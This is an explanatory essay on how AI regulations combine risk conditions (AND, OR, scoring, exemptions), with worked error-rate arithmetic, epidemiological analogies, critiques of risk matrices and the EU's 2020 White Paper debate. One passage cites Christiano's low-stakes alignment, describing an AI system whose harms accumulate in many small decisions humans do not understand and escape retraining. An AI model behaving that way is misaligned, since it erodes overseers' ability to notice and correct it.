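# Why conjunctive risk criteria miss harms from systems deployed in low-stakes domains

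## What a risk trigger is and three ways to combine its conditions

A risk trigger is a test that determines whether a rule or an extra duty applies to a system, product or firm. Laws on banks, chemicals, consumer products and artificial intelligence (AI) contain such tests, as do AI companies' safety policies. Each requirement in the test is a condition. Some triggers have only one condition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of US banks, which face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve if they have $250 billion or more in assets. Other triggers have several conditions, and whoever writes the rule has to decide how to combine them.

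A conjunctive trigger applies only to a system that meets every condition. European Union documents call such conditions "cumulative criteria". In 2020, for example, the European Commission proposed singling out AI that combined a risky sector with a risky use. Software for entertainment, advertising or companionship tends to fail any condition that requires a dangerous field of use, and failing one condition keeps it outside the rule, whatever harm it does.

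### Why regulators sort systems first

Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard professor who leads a programme for regulators at the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, points out that agencies with limited resources must choose which rules to enforce and decide what to do about risks that no rule covers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advises in its toolkit on inspections that the number of visits and the money spent should rise with the level of risk. But over half of its members do not let enforcement authorities base their activities on risk criteria, according to the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness*. In those countries, legislators presumably have to do more of the sorting earlier, when they decide whom a rule covers.

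Firms also bear compliance costs. Digital Watch's *OECD calls for smarter regulation to boost competitiveness and innovation* reports that more than three-quarters of the business organisations in an OECD survey said full compliance costs too much. Business groups have an obvious interest in saying so, but reports, records, permits and inspections do take staff time, and small firms have less to spare.

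Firms also want to know in advance which rules apply to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that developers prepare better if they learn early that a rule covers them. Only some conditions allow this. A developer can estimate the computing power for a new AI model before training it, but can only find out how many people use the model after release. The EU's Court of Justice also requires that people can "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are", and Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, uses this passage to argue that legal definitions must be precise.

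Any trigger will make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a harmful case that the trigger leaves out, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it includes. Lawyers call a rule with misses under-inclusive and a rule with false alarms over-inclusive. Schuett measures both against the regulation's objective, so what counts as a miss depends on what the law is meant to do. Leaving out a music app is not a miss for a law on medical devices, but it might be for a law meant to protect health from AI in general.

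The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, a response to the 2020 plan, describes the consequences of both mistakes. A developer who wrongly classes a harmless product as high-risk does needless work. If a developer wrongly classes a dangerous product as low-risk, the error may be discovered only after consumers have been harmed. The response also notes that risk is a continuum, so any yes-or-no line will put some similar systems on opposite sides.

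Leaving a system out therefore does not show that it is safe. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) makes this argument about the EU's extra duties for the most advanced AI models. Legislators may have good reasons to confine those duties to a few models, but the limits "serve practical policy purposes" and do not show that other models pose no systemic risk.

### What "low-stakes" describes

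A low-stakes domain is a field where people think a single use or decision cannot do serious harm. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) names spam filters and video game AI as uses with negligible risk, which carry minimal or no duties under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adopted in 2024. It is reasonable not to worry much about one bad song recommendation, but that judgement concerns a single use, and popular software is used an enormous number of times.

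Three invented systems show the difference:

- A hospital triage tool ranks 200,000 emergency patients a year by urgency. One patient in 1,000 suffers serious harm because of a wrong ranking.
- A playlist generator picks songs for two million listeners and harms nobody.
- A social media feed selects posts for a billion users. In a given year, one user in 100,000 suffers serious harm that would not have happened without it.

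The triage tool is a hundred times more dangerous to each person it affects. It harms 200 people a year. The feed harms 10,000. This total across everyone affected is the aggregate harm, and a condition that looks only at the single use leaves it out of account. (Whether real feeds do harm on anything like this scale is an empirical matter, and the numbers here settle nothing about it.)

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew the same distinction in a more technical setting. *Low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes when no handful of decisions matters much and what matters is the system's average behavior over a long period. Christiano adds that such a situation can still be very risky, because it can "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans do not understand.

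His definition also assumes that people have time to collect data on how the system behaves and retrain it before the damage accumulates, which is why low stakes are reassuring. His target is for the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, to grow no faster than *ρk√T*, where *ρ* is the most that one decision can matter, *k* is the delay before the system learns from its results, and *T* is the number of decisions. A long delay makes this bound worse even when *ρ* is tiny. The argument also needs a good measure of what is going wrong. If a trigger exempts a system from monitoring because each use is minor, and nobody else monitors it, the retraining that made low stakes tolerable may never happen.

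### AND, OR and points

Suppose a legislator can use three conditions: the system operates in a sensitive sector such as health, a single error can seriously injure someone, and the system affects more than 100 million people. The triage tool meets the sector and injury conditions. The feed meets only the reach condition, and the playlist generator meets none.

A conjunctive trigger that requires both a sensitive sector and a dangerous single error covers the triage tool, correctly excludes the playlist generator, and misses the feed. Requiring reach as well would exclude the triage tool and still miss the feed, which already fails the other two conditions. Adding a condition with AND can only shrink the set of systems a trigger covers.

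A disjunctive trigger applies to any system that meets at least one condition. If all three conditions are joined by OR, the trigger covers the triage tool and the feed but not the playlist generator. It also produces false alarms by covering some systems that nobody needs to regulate. Software that plans menus for a hospital canteen is covered because it works in the health sector, and a phone calculator with 300 million users is covered because of its reach.

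A scoring trigger adds points across factors and applies when the total reaches a cut-off. Suppose a sensitive sector earns two points and a dangerous single error three, while reach earns one point at a million people, two at ten million, three at 100 million and four at a billion. The triage tool then scores five, the feed four, the calculator three, the canteen software two and the playlist generator one. A cut-off of four covers only the triage tool and the feed. Raising it to five would exclude the feed, while lowering it to three would include the calculator. Whoever sets these numbers has to decide how much reach counts relative to injury, which is a policy judgement.

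AND and OR are the two ends of a counting rule. *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2005) describes tests that accept anything meeting at least *t* out of *m* criteria. Setting *t* = 1 gives OR, and setting *t* = *m* gives AND. The paper fits a probabilistic version of the rule to 569 breast tumours, using seven features of the cells to predict which were malignant. Requiring at least two features fitted the data best, and requiring all seven fitted worst. One medical data set cannot show a legislator where to set *t*, but it does illustrate that neither AND nor OR is a natural default. Counting also ignores how far something exceeds a condition. "At least two of three" would still leave out the feed, which meets only one condition, though by an enormous margin. The feed was included above because it earned points for degrees of reach.

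A nested trigger mixes AND and OR. An example is "more than 100 million users, and at least one of the following: the system builds a profile of each user, or it recommends posts by strangers". This trigger covers the feed but not the calculator. It also excludes the playlist generator, which builds profiles but has too few users. The triage tool is excluded because it has too few users as well, which is a bad result if this is the only trigger in the law.

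| Trigger | Triage tool | Playlist generator | Billion-user feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive: sensitive sector AND dangerous single error | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Disjunctive: sector OR dangerous single error OR reach | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Scoring: at least four points | Covered (5) | Not covered (1) | Covered (4) |
| Nested: reach AND (profiles OR strangers' posts) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

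A legislator could join the conjunctive and nested triggers with OR and classify all three systems correctly, without covering the canteen software or the calculator. But the example started from knowing which systems were harmful, and real rules have to work on systems that don't exist yet.

### How exemptions reverse the logic

Many laws set a broad rule and then exempt some systems. In an exemption, the word "and" widens the rule's coverage instead of narrowing it. If an exemption requires conditions A and B, a system that fails either one stays under the rule. Logicians write this as NOT (A AND B) = (NOT A) OR (NOT B).

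American rules on software for doctors have this structure. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets all four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a professional's decision without dictating it, and must let the professional check the basis for the advice. The guidance includes a real counterpart to the triage tool, software that reads a radiologist's findings and indicates whether to send a stroke patient to a major stroke centre. It analyses no images, but it gives a specific and urgent directive, so it remains a device. Software that lists treatment options for kidney failure, shows its sources and is not used for urgent decisions can be exempt. A catch-all clause also lets the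 health secretary bring software back under regulation, even if it meets all four criteria, on finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

A demanding exemption keeps a system regulated only if the broad rule already covers it. The playlist generator also fails the FDA's four criteria for exemption, but it is not a medical device because nobody sells it for a medical purpose.

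The EU's AI Act has an exemption of the opposite kind. Its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four grounds on which a listed system can escape that label. One is that the system performs only a narrow procedural task; another is that it merely prepares the way for a human assessment. Any one ground is enough, so the high-risk duties reach only those listed systems that fail all four, plus any listed system that profiles people, which can never use the exemption. (Amendments of July 2026 moved the deadlines for many high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.)

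Who applies the exemption matters almost as much as its wording. The EU legislator set the risk levels, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the abstract criteria leave part of the concrete assessment to the companies that provide or use a system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns, based on experience with an earlier AI rule in New York, that a policy may fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them. The AI Act partly guards against this by requiring a provider that claims the exemption to document its reasoning and register the system.

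Even the meaning of "and" can be uncertain. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), Mark Pulsifer, a drug offender, sought relief from a 15-year minimum sentence under a provision for defendants who do "not have" three kinds of criminal record, A, B and C. He had A and B but not C. He argued that only having all three would disqualify him, while the government argued that any one would. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that grammar permitted both readings but ruled for the government, six to three, largely because Pulsifer's reading would have made A redundant. Federal appeals courts had earlier split four to three on the same sentence. Anyone drafting an exemption for AI systems could avoid the problem by writing "any of" or "all of".

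### A gap in a trigger and a gap in the law

Annex III has no entry for playlists or social media feeds. Under the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission can add a use only if it falls within an area already listed *and* poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. The number of people affected counts towards the risk, but entertainment is not a listed area, so a system offered purely as entertainment fails the first condition however large its audience.

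This gap in one trigger does not mean that the feed is unregulated. The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, imposes greater scrutiny on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a feed with a billion users worldwide could easily exceed that threshold. The law as a whole has a gap only if no other rule deals with the harm. Showing this requires checking which other laws cover the system and whether their duties address the harm. A duty to label advertisements, for example, does little about how a feed ranks posts. The Commission must also consider what existing EU law provides when it weighs an addition to Annex III.

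A narrow trigger can therefore be sensible when another law covers the harms it leaves out, and the objection to conjunctive triggers applies only when no other law does. In each real case, we should ask whether requiring every condition leaves serious harm that no other law covers, and how much a broader trigger would burden regulators and firms.

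## How requiring every condition lets harm through

Nobody can know in advance whether a new system will do serious harm, so legislators rely on conditions that tend to go with harm, such as use in a risky sector. They will misclassify some systems whichever condition they use, and combining two conditions changes both the number and the kind of mistakes.

### Error rates of AND and OR

Suppose a regulator has 10,000 systems to sort, of which 100 are harmful. Condition A is true of 90% of the harmful systems and 10% of the harmless ones. Condition B is true of 80% of the harmful systems and 20% of the harmless ones. Suppose the conditions are independent within each group, so meeting A makes a system no more or less likely to meet B.

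Let *d* be the share of harmful systems that meet a condition and *f* the share of harmless systems that meet it. AND detects a harmful system only if both conditions do, while OR misses one only if both conditions miss it. This gives:

- AND detects *d₁d₂* = 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and wrongly flags *f₁f₂* = 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.
- OR detects 1 − (1 − *d₁*)(1 − *d₂*) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 98% and wrongly flags 1 − (1 − *f₁*)(1 − *f₂*) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%.

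| Trigger | Harmful systems caught (of 100) | Harmless systems flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90 | 990 |
| B alone | 80 | 1,980 |
| A AND B | 72 | 198 |
| A OR B | 98 | 2,772 |

The AND rule misses 28 harmful systems, more than either condition would miss alone. The OR rule catches 26 more than the AND rule but adds 2,574 false alarms, or 99 for each extra harmful system caught. On these numbers, the OR rule is worth using only if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

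That ratio depends heavily on how common harmful systems are. If half of the 10,000 systems were harmful, OR would catch 1,300 more of them than AND and add 1,300 false alarms, a ratio of one to one. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives the same formulas for medical tests and likewise finds that AND generally gives the better balance for rare diseases and OR for common ones.

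A rule that requires every condition misses more harmful systems as conditions are added. If each of five independent conditions is true of 90% of harmful systems, only 59% meet all five. Counting rules, which require only a minimum number of conditions, do better here. Suppose there are three independent conditions, each with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. Requiring all three detects 73% of harmful systems and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, while requiring any one detects 99.9% and wrongly flags 27%. Requiring at least two detects 97% and wrongly flags 3%, which is better on both measures than using any single condition.

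### When the conditions are related

Real conditions are often not independent. Whatever the relationship between them, AND detects at least *d₁* + *d₂* − 1 of the harmful systems (or zero, if that number is negative) and at most the smaller of *d₁* and *d₂*. In the example, AND detects 70% if A and B miss entirely different systems, 80% if B also misses everything that A misses, and otherwise something in between. By the same reasoning, OR detects between 90% and 100%. These limits are called the Boole–Fréchet inequalities.

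In medicine, two tests are often positively correlated among people who have the disease, so requiring both to be positive (AND) misses fewer cases than it would if the tests were independent. Böttcher and colleagues compared nine antibody tests for COVID-19 in pairs. Among infected people, both tests in a pair were positive about 1.4 times as often, on average, as independence would predict. But all nine tests look for signs of the same infection, while the conditions in a risk law may pick out systems that do harm in quite different ways, and such conditions can be negatively correlated. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which two tests always disagree and AND detects nothing.

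Suppose half of all harmful systems make grave errors in sensitive sectors, and the other half do slight harm to each member of an enormous audience. The conditions "sensitive sector" and "enormous audience" then each detect a different half of the harmful systems. If the conditions were independent, requiring both would catch 25% of these systems. Here it catches none, while requiring either one catches them all. The 70% minimum in the earlier example was high only because each condition detected most harmful systems on its own.

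### Small risks spread over many people

Some conditions limit the risk to each person. Suppose a trigger applies to any system that seriously harms more than one user in 10,000 a year. A diagnostic tool that harms 1 in 1,000 of its 50,000 patients harms 50 people and exceeds the limit tenfold. The billion-user feed from the earlier example harms 10,000 people, but that is 1 in 100,000 users, a tenth of the limit. It could harm 100,000 people a year without exceeding the limit.

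Replacing the limit on individual risk with a limit on total harm of 100 people a year would catch the feed but miss the diagnostic tool, even though the tool poses a much higher risk to each patient. A trigger that applies when a system exceeds *either* limit catches both systems, but one that requires a system to exceed both limits misses the feed and the tool.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in 1985 that many people at a small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at a high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all babies and 51% of the babies with the syndrome. Mothers aged 40 and over had at least 18 times the risk but had 13% of the affected babies.

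Rose also had data on something close to a conjunctive trigger. In a British heart disease project, 2% of the men had signs of a poor blood supply to the heart as well as other risk factors. Within five years, 22% of them had a heart attack, compared with 4% of all the men. A doctor with limited time would rightly start with this group, but 88% of the heart attacks happened to men outside it.

Later research has found the same pattern in other diseases. *Distribution of Major Health Risks*, an analysis of global data, found it for stroke, diarrhoea and lower respiratory infections as well as heart disease. *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening* found that screening for high risk would miss most future cases of dementia. It also cites a study of four dementia risk scores in which a cut-off chosen to minimise false alarms missed 84% to 91% of later cases.

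The pattern is common but doesn't hold for every harm. Marmot reports in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that 95% of the lung cancer deaths in a group of British civil servants were among smokers, so a single condition, smoking, picked out nearly all of them. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* accordingly argues that targeting a high-risk group can be more efficient when many of the cases arise there. For AI, we would need to know how a harm is distributed across products before deciding that a narrow trigger misses most of it.

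Rose also saw that broad measures can offer each person so little benefit that a small side effect cancels it. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. A safety duty on a huge platform could go wrong in the same way. An age check that wrongly locked out one user in 1,000 would lock out a million of the feed's billion users.

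### Failing the cheapest condition

So far we have assumed that systems stay the same while the regulator classifies them, but firms can change their products or how they describe them. A firm can escape a conjunctive trigger by failing any one condition, so it can choose the one that is cheapest to fail. To escape a disjunctive trigger, it must fail every condition it meets. More generally, if a trigger requires at least *t* conditions and a firm meets *k* of them, the firm must fail *k* − *t* + 1 of those to escape.

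Suppose a firm meets three conditions. Leaving a sensitive sector would cost it $50 million, shrinking its user base would cost $20 million, and rewriting the product's intended purpose would cost $10,000. If a rule applies only to firms that meet all three conditions, the firm can escape it for $10,000 by rewriting the intended purpose. If meeting any one condition is enough, the firm would have to change all three, at a cost of just over $70 million, and would probably rather comply.

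European accounting rules provide some evidence. A private company usually moves from the "small" to the "medium" category, and has to publish more about its finances, after it exceeds two of three limits (on assets, sales and staff) for two years running. A company over exactly two limits can stay small by getting back under one. *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya, 2018) looks for firms bunched just below the limits in 12 countries from 2003 to 2011. It estimates that at least 8% of firms that would otherwise have been just above a limit kept themselves below it to avoid publishing an income statement. Firms that did this by holding down their assets gave up about 6.5% of those assets on average.

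The cost of staying under a limit depended on the condition. Bernard and colleagues calculate that selling unpaid invoices at a discount and repaying debt to cut assets by 6.5% would cost about 8% of a year's earnings. A British firm that paid overtime to avoid hiring one more worker would spend roughly £12,000, or 15% of the median earnings of firms near the limit. Few firms split in two, which would reduce assets, sales and staff at once, but in Germany typically costs more than €20,000 in fees alone.

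These firms gave up real assets to avoid a rule about publishing accounts. Changing a system's intended purpose may take only new marketing and instructions, so we might expect more avoidance there, although accounting data cannot confirm this.

A firm can escape a rule without changing anything if the firm itself decides whether it meets the conditions. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit, but it gives them substantial discretion over whether a tool is in scope. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law, has decided that its tool is out of scope, or uses no such tool. The state comptroller later audited the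 city's enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### Sector lists and the record of past harm

Conjunctive triggers can also miss harms because legislators draw up lists of risky sectors largely from fields where people have already been harmed. If a new kind of product does harm in another sector, a trigger that requires a listed sector will not cover it until someone amends the list.

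Risk scores that rely on incident records have this weakness, and we can measure it. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed scoring method for AI risks, sets a risk's initial likelihood by how often similar incidents appear in a public database. The most frequently reported kinds get 5 out of 5, while emerging risks may get 1 or 2. If both have an impact of 4, multiplying likelihood by impact gives the frequently reported risk 20 points and the emerging one 4 or 8. The method then adjusts these scores using other sources, which may correct some of the error.

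Harm from very popular products may also take longer to document. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing individuals would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because the sick and the healthy would differ only in susceptibility. When a faulty medical device injures a patient, investigators can examine both the patient and the device. But if nearly everyone uses social media and it slightly worsens sleep or mood, researchers have few non-users for comparison, and no particular user can show that the feed was responsible.

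The argument has limits. Legislators can list a sector because they foresee harm there, before any occurs. Past harm is also decent evidence of future harm, since errors in hospitals and power stations will continue to kill people. An incomplete list does much less damage in a disjunctive trigger, where a system outside the listed sectors can still qualify on reach or severity. In a conjunctive trigger, a catch-all clause can limit the damage if it lets the authority go beyond the listed sectors.

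### How a score can hide an AND

Scoring triggers can reduce this problem because a high value on one factor can make up for a low value on another, but how much they help depends on the cut-off. Suppose a trigger gives 0 to 20 points on each of five factors and applies at 60. A system with the maximum on two factors and nothing on the other three gets 40 points, so the trigger doesn't apply, however bad those two factors are. A system must score on at least three factors to reach 60, so the trigger still has a conjunctive requirement, although an unstated one.

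A point score implicitly requires a system to score on a minimum number of factors, which is the cut-off divided by the maximum for one factor, rounded up. With five factors worth up to 20 points each, a cut-off of 20 lets one extreme factor trigger the rule, much like OR, while a cut-off of 100 requires the maximum on all five, which is a very strict AND. A legislator who wants to keep a cut-off of 60 can add that the maximum on any one factor triggers the rule whatever the total. This matters in practice because bank regulators and the Canadian government both use point scores.

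Multiplying factors makes the problem worse, because one low factor lowers the whole score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that multiplies a hazard's frequency, its severity and how hard it is to observe, giving a score from 1 to 64. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, a hazard with the maximum on two and the minimum on the third scores 16, a quarter of the top score. Severity partly depends on speed of onset, so harm that builds up gradually tends to score lower. The reviewers gave the company 0% on how precisely it defined its method, partly because it was unclear how the company arrived at the score for each component.

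#### Cox on risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists it among the tools for managing risks from general-purpose AI. In its example, severity runs from 1 (a mild inconvenience to the user) to 5 (a death, or at least $10 million in damage), and likelihood runs from 1 (below 1%) to 5 (above 90%). A near-certain inconvenience scores 5 × 1 = 5, the same as a death with a chance below 1%. The calculation leaves out how many people suffer the inconvenience.

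In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed such grids mathematically and found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give the same rating to very different risks, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Different users may also rate the same risk in opposite ways, since judging severity is partly subjective.

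Cox also asked how to colour a matrix to avoid the worst errors, taking risk to be likelihood times severity. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three requirements. Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell. Raising likelihood and severity together must not take a hazard from green to red without an intermediate colour. And equal risks should get the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes. It follows that the whole lowest row and column must be green, and that the next row and column cannot contain red. The cells in the lowest row and column always include some tiny risks, because anything multiplied by a number close to zero is close to zero.

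In a three-by-three matrix this leaves one red cell, where likelihood and severity are both in the top category. So even a carefully built matrix requires both conditions for its top rating, and any hazard in the lowest category for either one is green. A hazard that is certain to happen and has a severity of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 has a risk of 0.30 but is green. One with likelihood and severity both at 0.4 is yellow, though its risk is only 0.16. In this example the matrix underrates frequent, mild harm, which is the kind people expect from low-stakes software.

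Cox calls risk matrices "worse than useless" for hazards that are rarer the more severe they are. Suppose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, and a two-by-two matrix divides each at 0.5. A hazard with 0.375 on both has a risk (likelihood times severity) of 0.14, and the matrix rates it "low". A hazard with severity 0.65 and likelihood 0.10 has a risk of only 0.065, but the matrix rates it "medium". Every medium hazard in this example has a lower risk than every low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

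Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the concern on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. The more severe infections were much rarer. The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, as Cox's work would suggest, but the matrix never put a real infection in a higher category than a riskier one. That error appeared only when they added data points generated from a fitted curve, and the underrated hazard was TT virus, a very common infection with very mild effects. They conclude that health agencies should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. The test was small, though, with twelve hazards from one field, and the severity figures were the researchers' own judgements.

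A more recent reply, *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), argues that Cox's main criticism applies to treating a rating as the product of likelihood and severity. It uses rainfall in Sydney as an example and offers a different way to issue and evaluate warnings, which is consistent with decision theory as long as the matrix adequately models the risk. That condition is hard to meet for a trigger, because a matrix that leaves out the number of people affected will misjudge aggregate harm however coherently people use it. JPT's *Risk management*, an article for petroleum engineers, found that most of the industry papers it examined coloured their matrices inconsistently. In online experiments with 2,699 people, *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) found that matrices did not always convey risks better than plain text.

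### When AND is the better choice

AND has advantages when a regulator has few inspectors. Suppose the agency in the first example can examine 300 systems a year. AND flags 270, so inspectors can examine them all and find the 72 harmful ones. OR flags 2,870. If inspectors choose 300 of these at random, they will find about ten harmful ones. They could start with the systems that meet both conditions and do at least as well as under AND, but the firms behind the other 2,600 systems would still have to carry out the duties the rule imposes.

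AND also requires fewer checks than OR, because a system that fails A doesn't need to be checked for B. Sorting the 10,000 systems takes 11,080 checks under AND and 18,920 under OR. Economists have studied the same trade-off inside organisations, where a project may need every manager's approval or only one manager's. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the circumstances that favour requiring only one approval were more plausible. Their later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), also accounts for the cost of evaluating projects. Both papers are about choosing projects, though, and a regulator's errors have different consequences.

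Costly false alarms also favour AND. If each one costs a firm $50,000 in paperwork and delay, and OR raises 99 of them for each extra harmful system it catches, then OR is worth using only if missing such a system would do at least about $5 million of harm. A feed that seriously harms 10,000 people would easily exceed that threshold, but a poor scheduling tool at a small company would not.

The choice is even easier when the conditions are accurate. If A and B each detect 99% of harmful systems and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, AND catches 98 of the 100 harmful systems and flags one harmless system. OR catches practically all 100 but flags 197 harmless systems. Few legislators would accept 196 more false flags to catch two more harmful systems. But a regulator can measure a condition's accuracy only against known harms, and a sector condition that performs well on them may do badly on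 a new kind.

Doctors often apply an AND rule in two stages. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains that HIV testing typically begins with a test that misses very few infections, followed by a more exacting one for those who test positive. The second test can be slow and expensive because few people need it. A regulator could similarly give many products a short questionnaire and audit only those with worrying answers. The quality of the first stage matters more than the order, since a case missed there never reaches the second test, as Fanshawe and colleagues note. A questionnaire that stops as soon as a firm answers "entertainment" would be a poor first stage because it would miss harmful entertainment software.

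## The European Commission's 2020 test of sector and use

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, set out its plans for a law on AI. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed new duties for "high-risk" applications only, on matters such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. An application would generally count as high-risk if it met both of these conditions:

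- It operates in a sector whose typical activities carry significant risks. The law would contain a complete list of these sectors, with periodic reviews. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security.
- Its use within that sector is likely to create significant risks. Regulators could judge this by the effects on people, such as injury, death, serious damage, a change in their legal rights, or anything they could not reasonably avoid.

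The use condition was there to exclude harmless software in risky sectors. The Commission's example was a hospital's appointment system, where a flaw would not normally be serious enough to justify new legislation. (That may be too generous. A scheduler that delayed urgent referrals by two weeks across a national health service could harm many patients, even if each delay looked minor.)

Some purposes would be high-risk in any sector. The Commission named recruitment and other uses that affect workers' rights, along with remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd from a distance. It said it could also consider other uses that affect consumer rights, but gave no example. An application would therefore be high-risk if it was a risky use in a listed sector or if it served one of these exceptional purposes. The Commission meant the exception for "exceptional instances",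 so most applications would still have to meet both the sector and use conditions.

| Application | Listed sector? | Risky use? | Exceptional purpose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage software | Yes | Yes | No | High-risk |
| Hospital appointment system | Yes | No | No | Not high-risk |
| Software that ranks applicants for shop jobs | No | Yes | Yes | High-risk |
| Targeted political advertising | No | Arguably | No | Not high-risk |
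| Song recommendations | No | No | No | Not high-risk |

### The case for a narrow test

The Commission's first reason was to avoid a disproportionate burden, especially on small firms. The sector condition would direct the new duties to the areas where the Commission thought harm was most likely. The earlier arithmetic of AND and OR supports this reasoning if dangerous applications are rare.

The Commission's second reason was legal certainty. It wanted the test to be easy for everyone concerned to understand and apply, and a list of sectors achieves this for firms outside those sectors. A game studio could read the list, find no mention of games and stop there. A hospital supplier would have much less certainty, because it would still have to decide whether the risks of its product were "significant".

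The Commission also stressed that applications outside the high-risk category would remain subject to all existing EU rules, including those on data protection, consumer rights and product safety. These rules would limit the harm from some risky applications that the test missed.

The EU's legislators used a similar argument when they amended the AI Act in 2026. One condition in the Act depends on whether a system is a "safety component" of a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the Act's definition of that term because the old one was unclear and risked classing systems as high-risk "beyond what is justified".

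### Targeted advertising and the objections of 2020

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises EU legislators on behalf of employers, workers and civil society groups, welcomed regulating by risk but found a gap in the sector condition. Its opinion *White paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), adopted by 207 votes to none with six abstentions, used targeted advertising as its example. Advertising is a low-risk sector, but the EESC argued that targeting can segregate people, discriminate against them and divide them, for instance during elections or through personalised prices. A law that applied only to listed sectors would not cover such advertising, however harmful, and the EESC warned that this would open a "window" for getting round the rules.

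The opinion recommended that the Commission list characteristics that make an application high-risk in any sector, and that effects on society and the environment count under the use condition. It did not specify the characteristics or give figures for the harm that targeted advertising does. The advertising example still works as an objection to the test's logic, because the test would exclude advertising even if it proved enormously harmful.

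The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that advises the EU on privacy, had raised broader objections two weeks earlier. The EDPS (2020) called the Commission's concept of high risk "too narrow" and saw the clause on exceptional cases as an acknowledgement that the definition was incomplete.

The EDPS wanted to keep the sector condition but change its function. A firm in a listed sector would be presumed to need to assess its application. A firm in any sector would have to assess a potentially harmful use, at least where the application processed personal data. The assessment would determine whether the application was high-risk, using criteria from data protection law that include the number of people affected. A firm that targeted political advertisements at individual voters would therefore have to assess its system, though it might still conclude that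 the risk was low.

Another complaint was that the use condition described harm too narrowly, mostly through effects on particular people or companies. Elsewhere in the White Paper, the Commission had recognised that AI can reduce people's privacy, restrict their freedom of expression and discriminate against them. The EDPS wanted regulators to consider effects on democracy, the rule of law, surveillance, the environment and market power as well. This would have helped regulators account for aggregate harm, because software that slightly distorts what millions of voters learn about a candidate may harm democracy without seriously injuring any one voter.

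The EDPS also objected to the White Paper's treatment of applications that were not high-risk. EU data protection law gives everyone who processes personal data some basic duties and adds more when the risk is high. In the EDPS's view, the White Paper took an "all or nothing" approach, in which the new duties applied only to high-risk applications. The EDPS proposed some safeguards for all AI, such as documentation, openness about a system's goals and design, and a way for people to seek redress.

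This last objection would apply to a disjunctive trigger too, because any threshold leaves some systems below it. But basic duties reduce the harm from each system the trigger misses. Suppose a system would injure 1,000 people a year without any new duties, 700 with basic duties and 400 with the full high-risk duties. If the law wrongly leaves it out of the high-risk category, an all-or-nothing design allows 600 avoidable injuries a year, while a layered design allows 300. The drawback is that even a phone calculator with AI features would have to meet the basic duties. The EDPS thought the layered approach in data protection law balanced burdens and benefits better, but it did not estimate what its safeguards would cost small firms.

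In the same opinion, the EDPS thought that extra rules on risks to individuals appeared unnecessary for AI that processes personal data, because data protection law already required risk assessments and security measures. Targeted advertising usually depends on personal data, so existing law may have covered its risks even though the White Paper's test did not.

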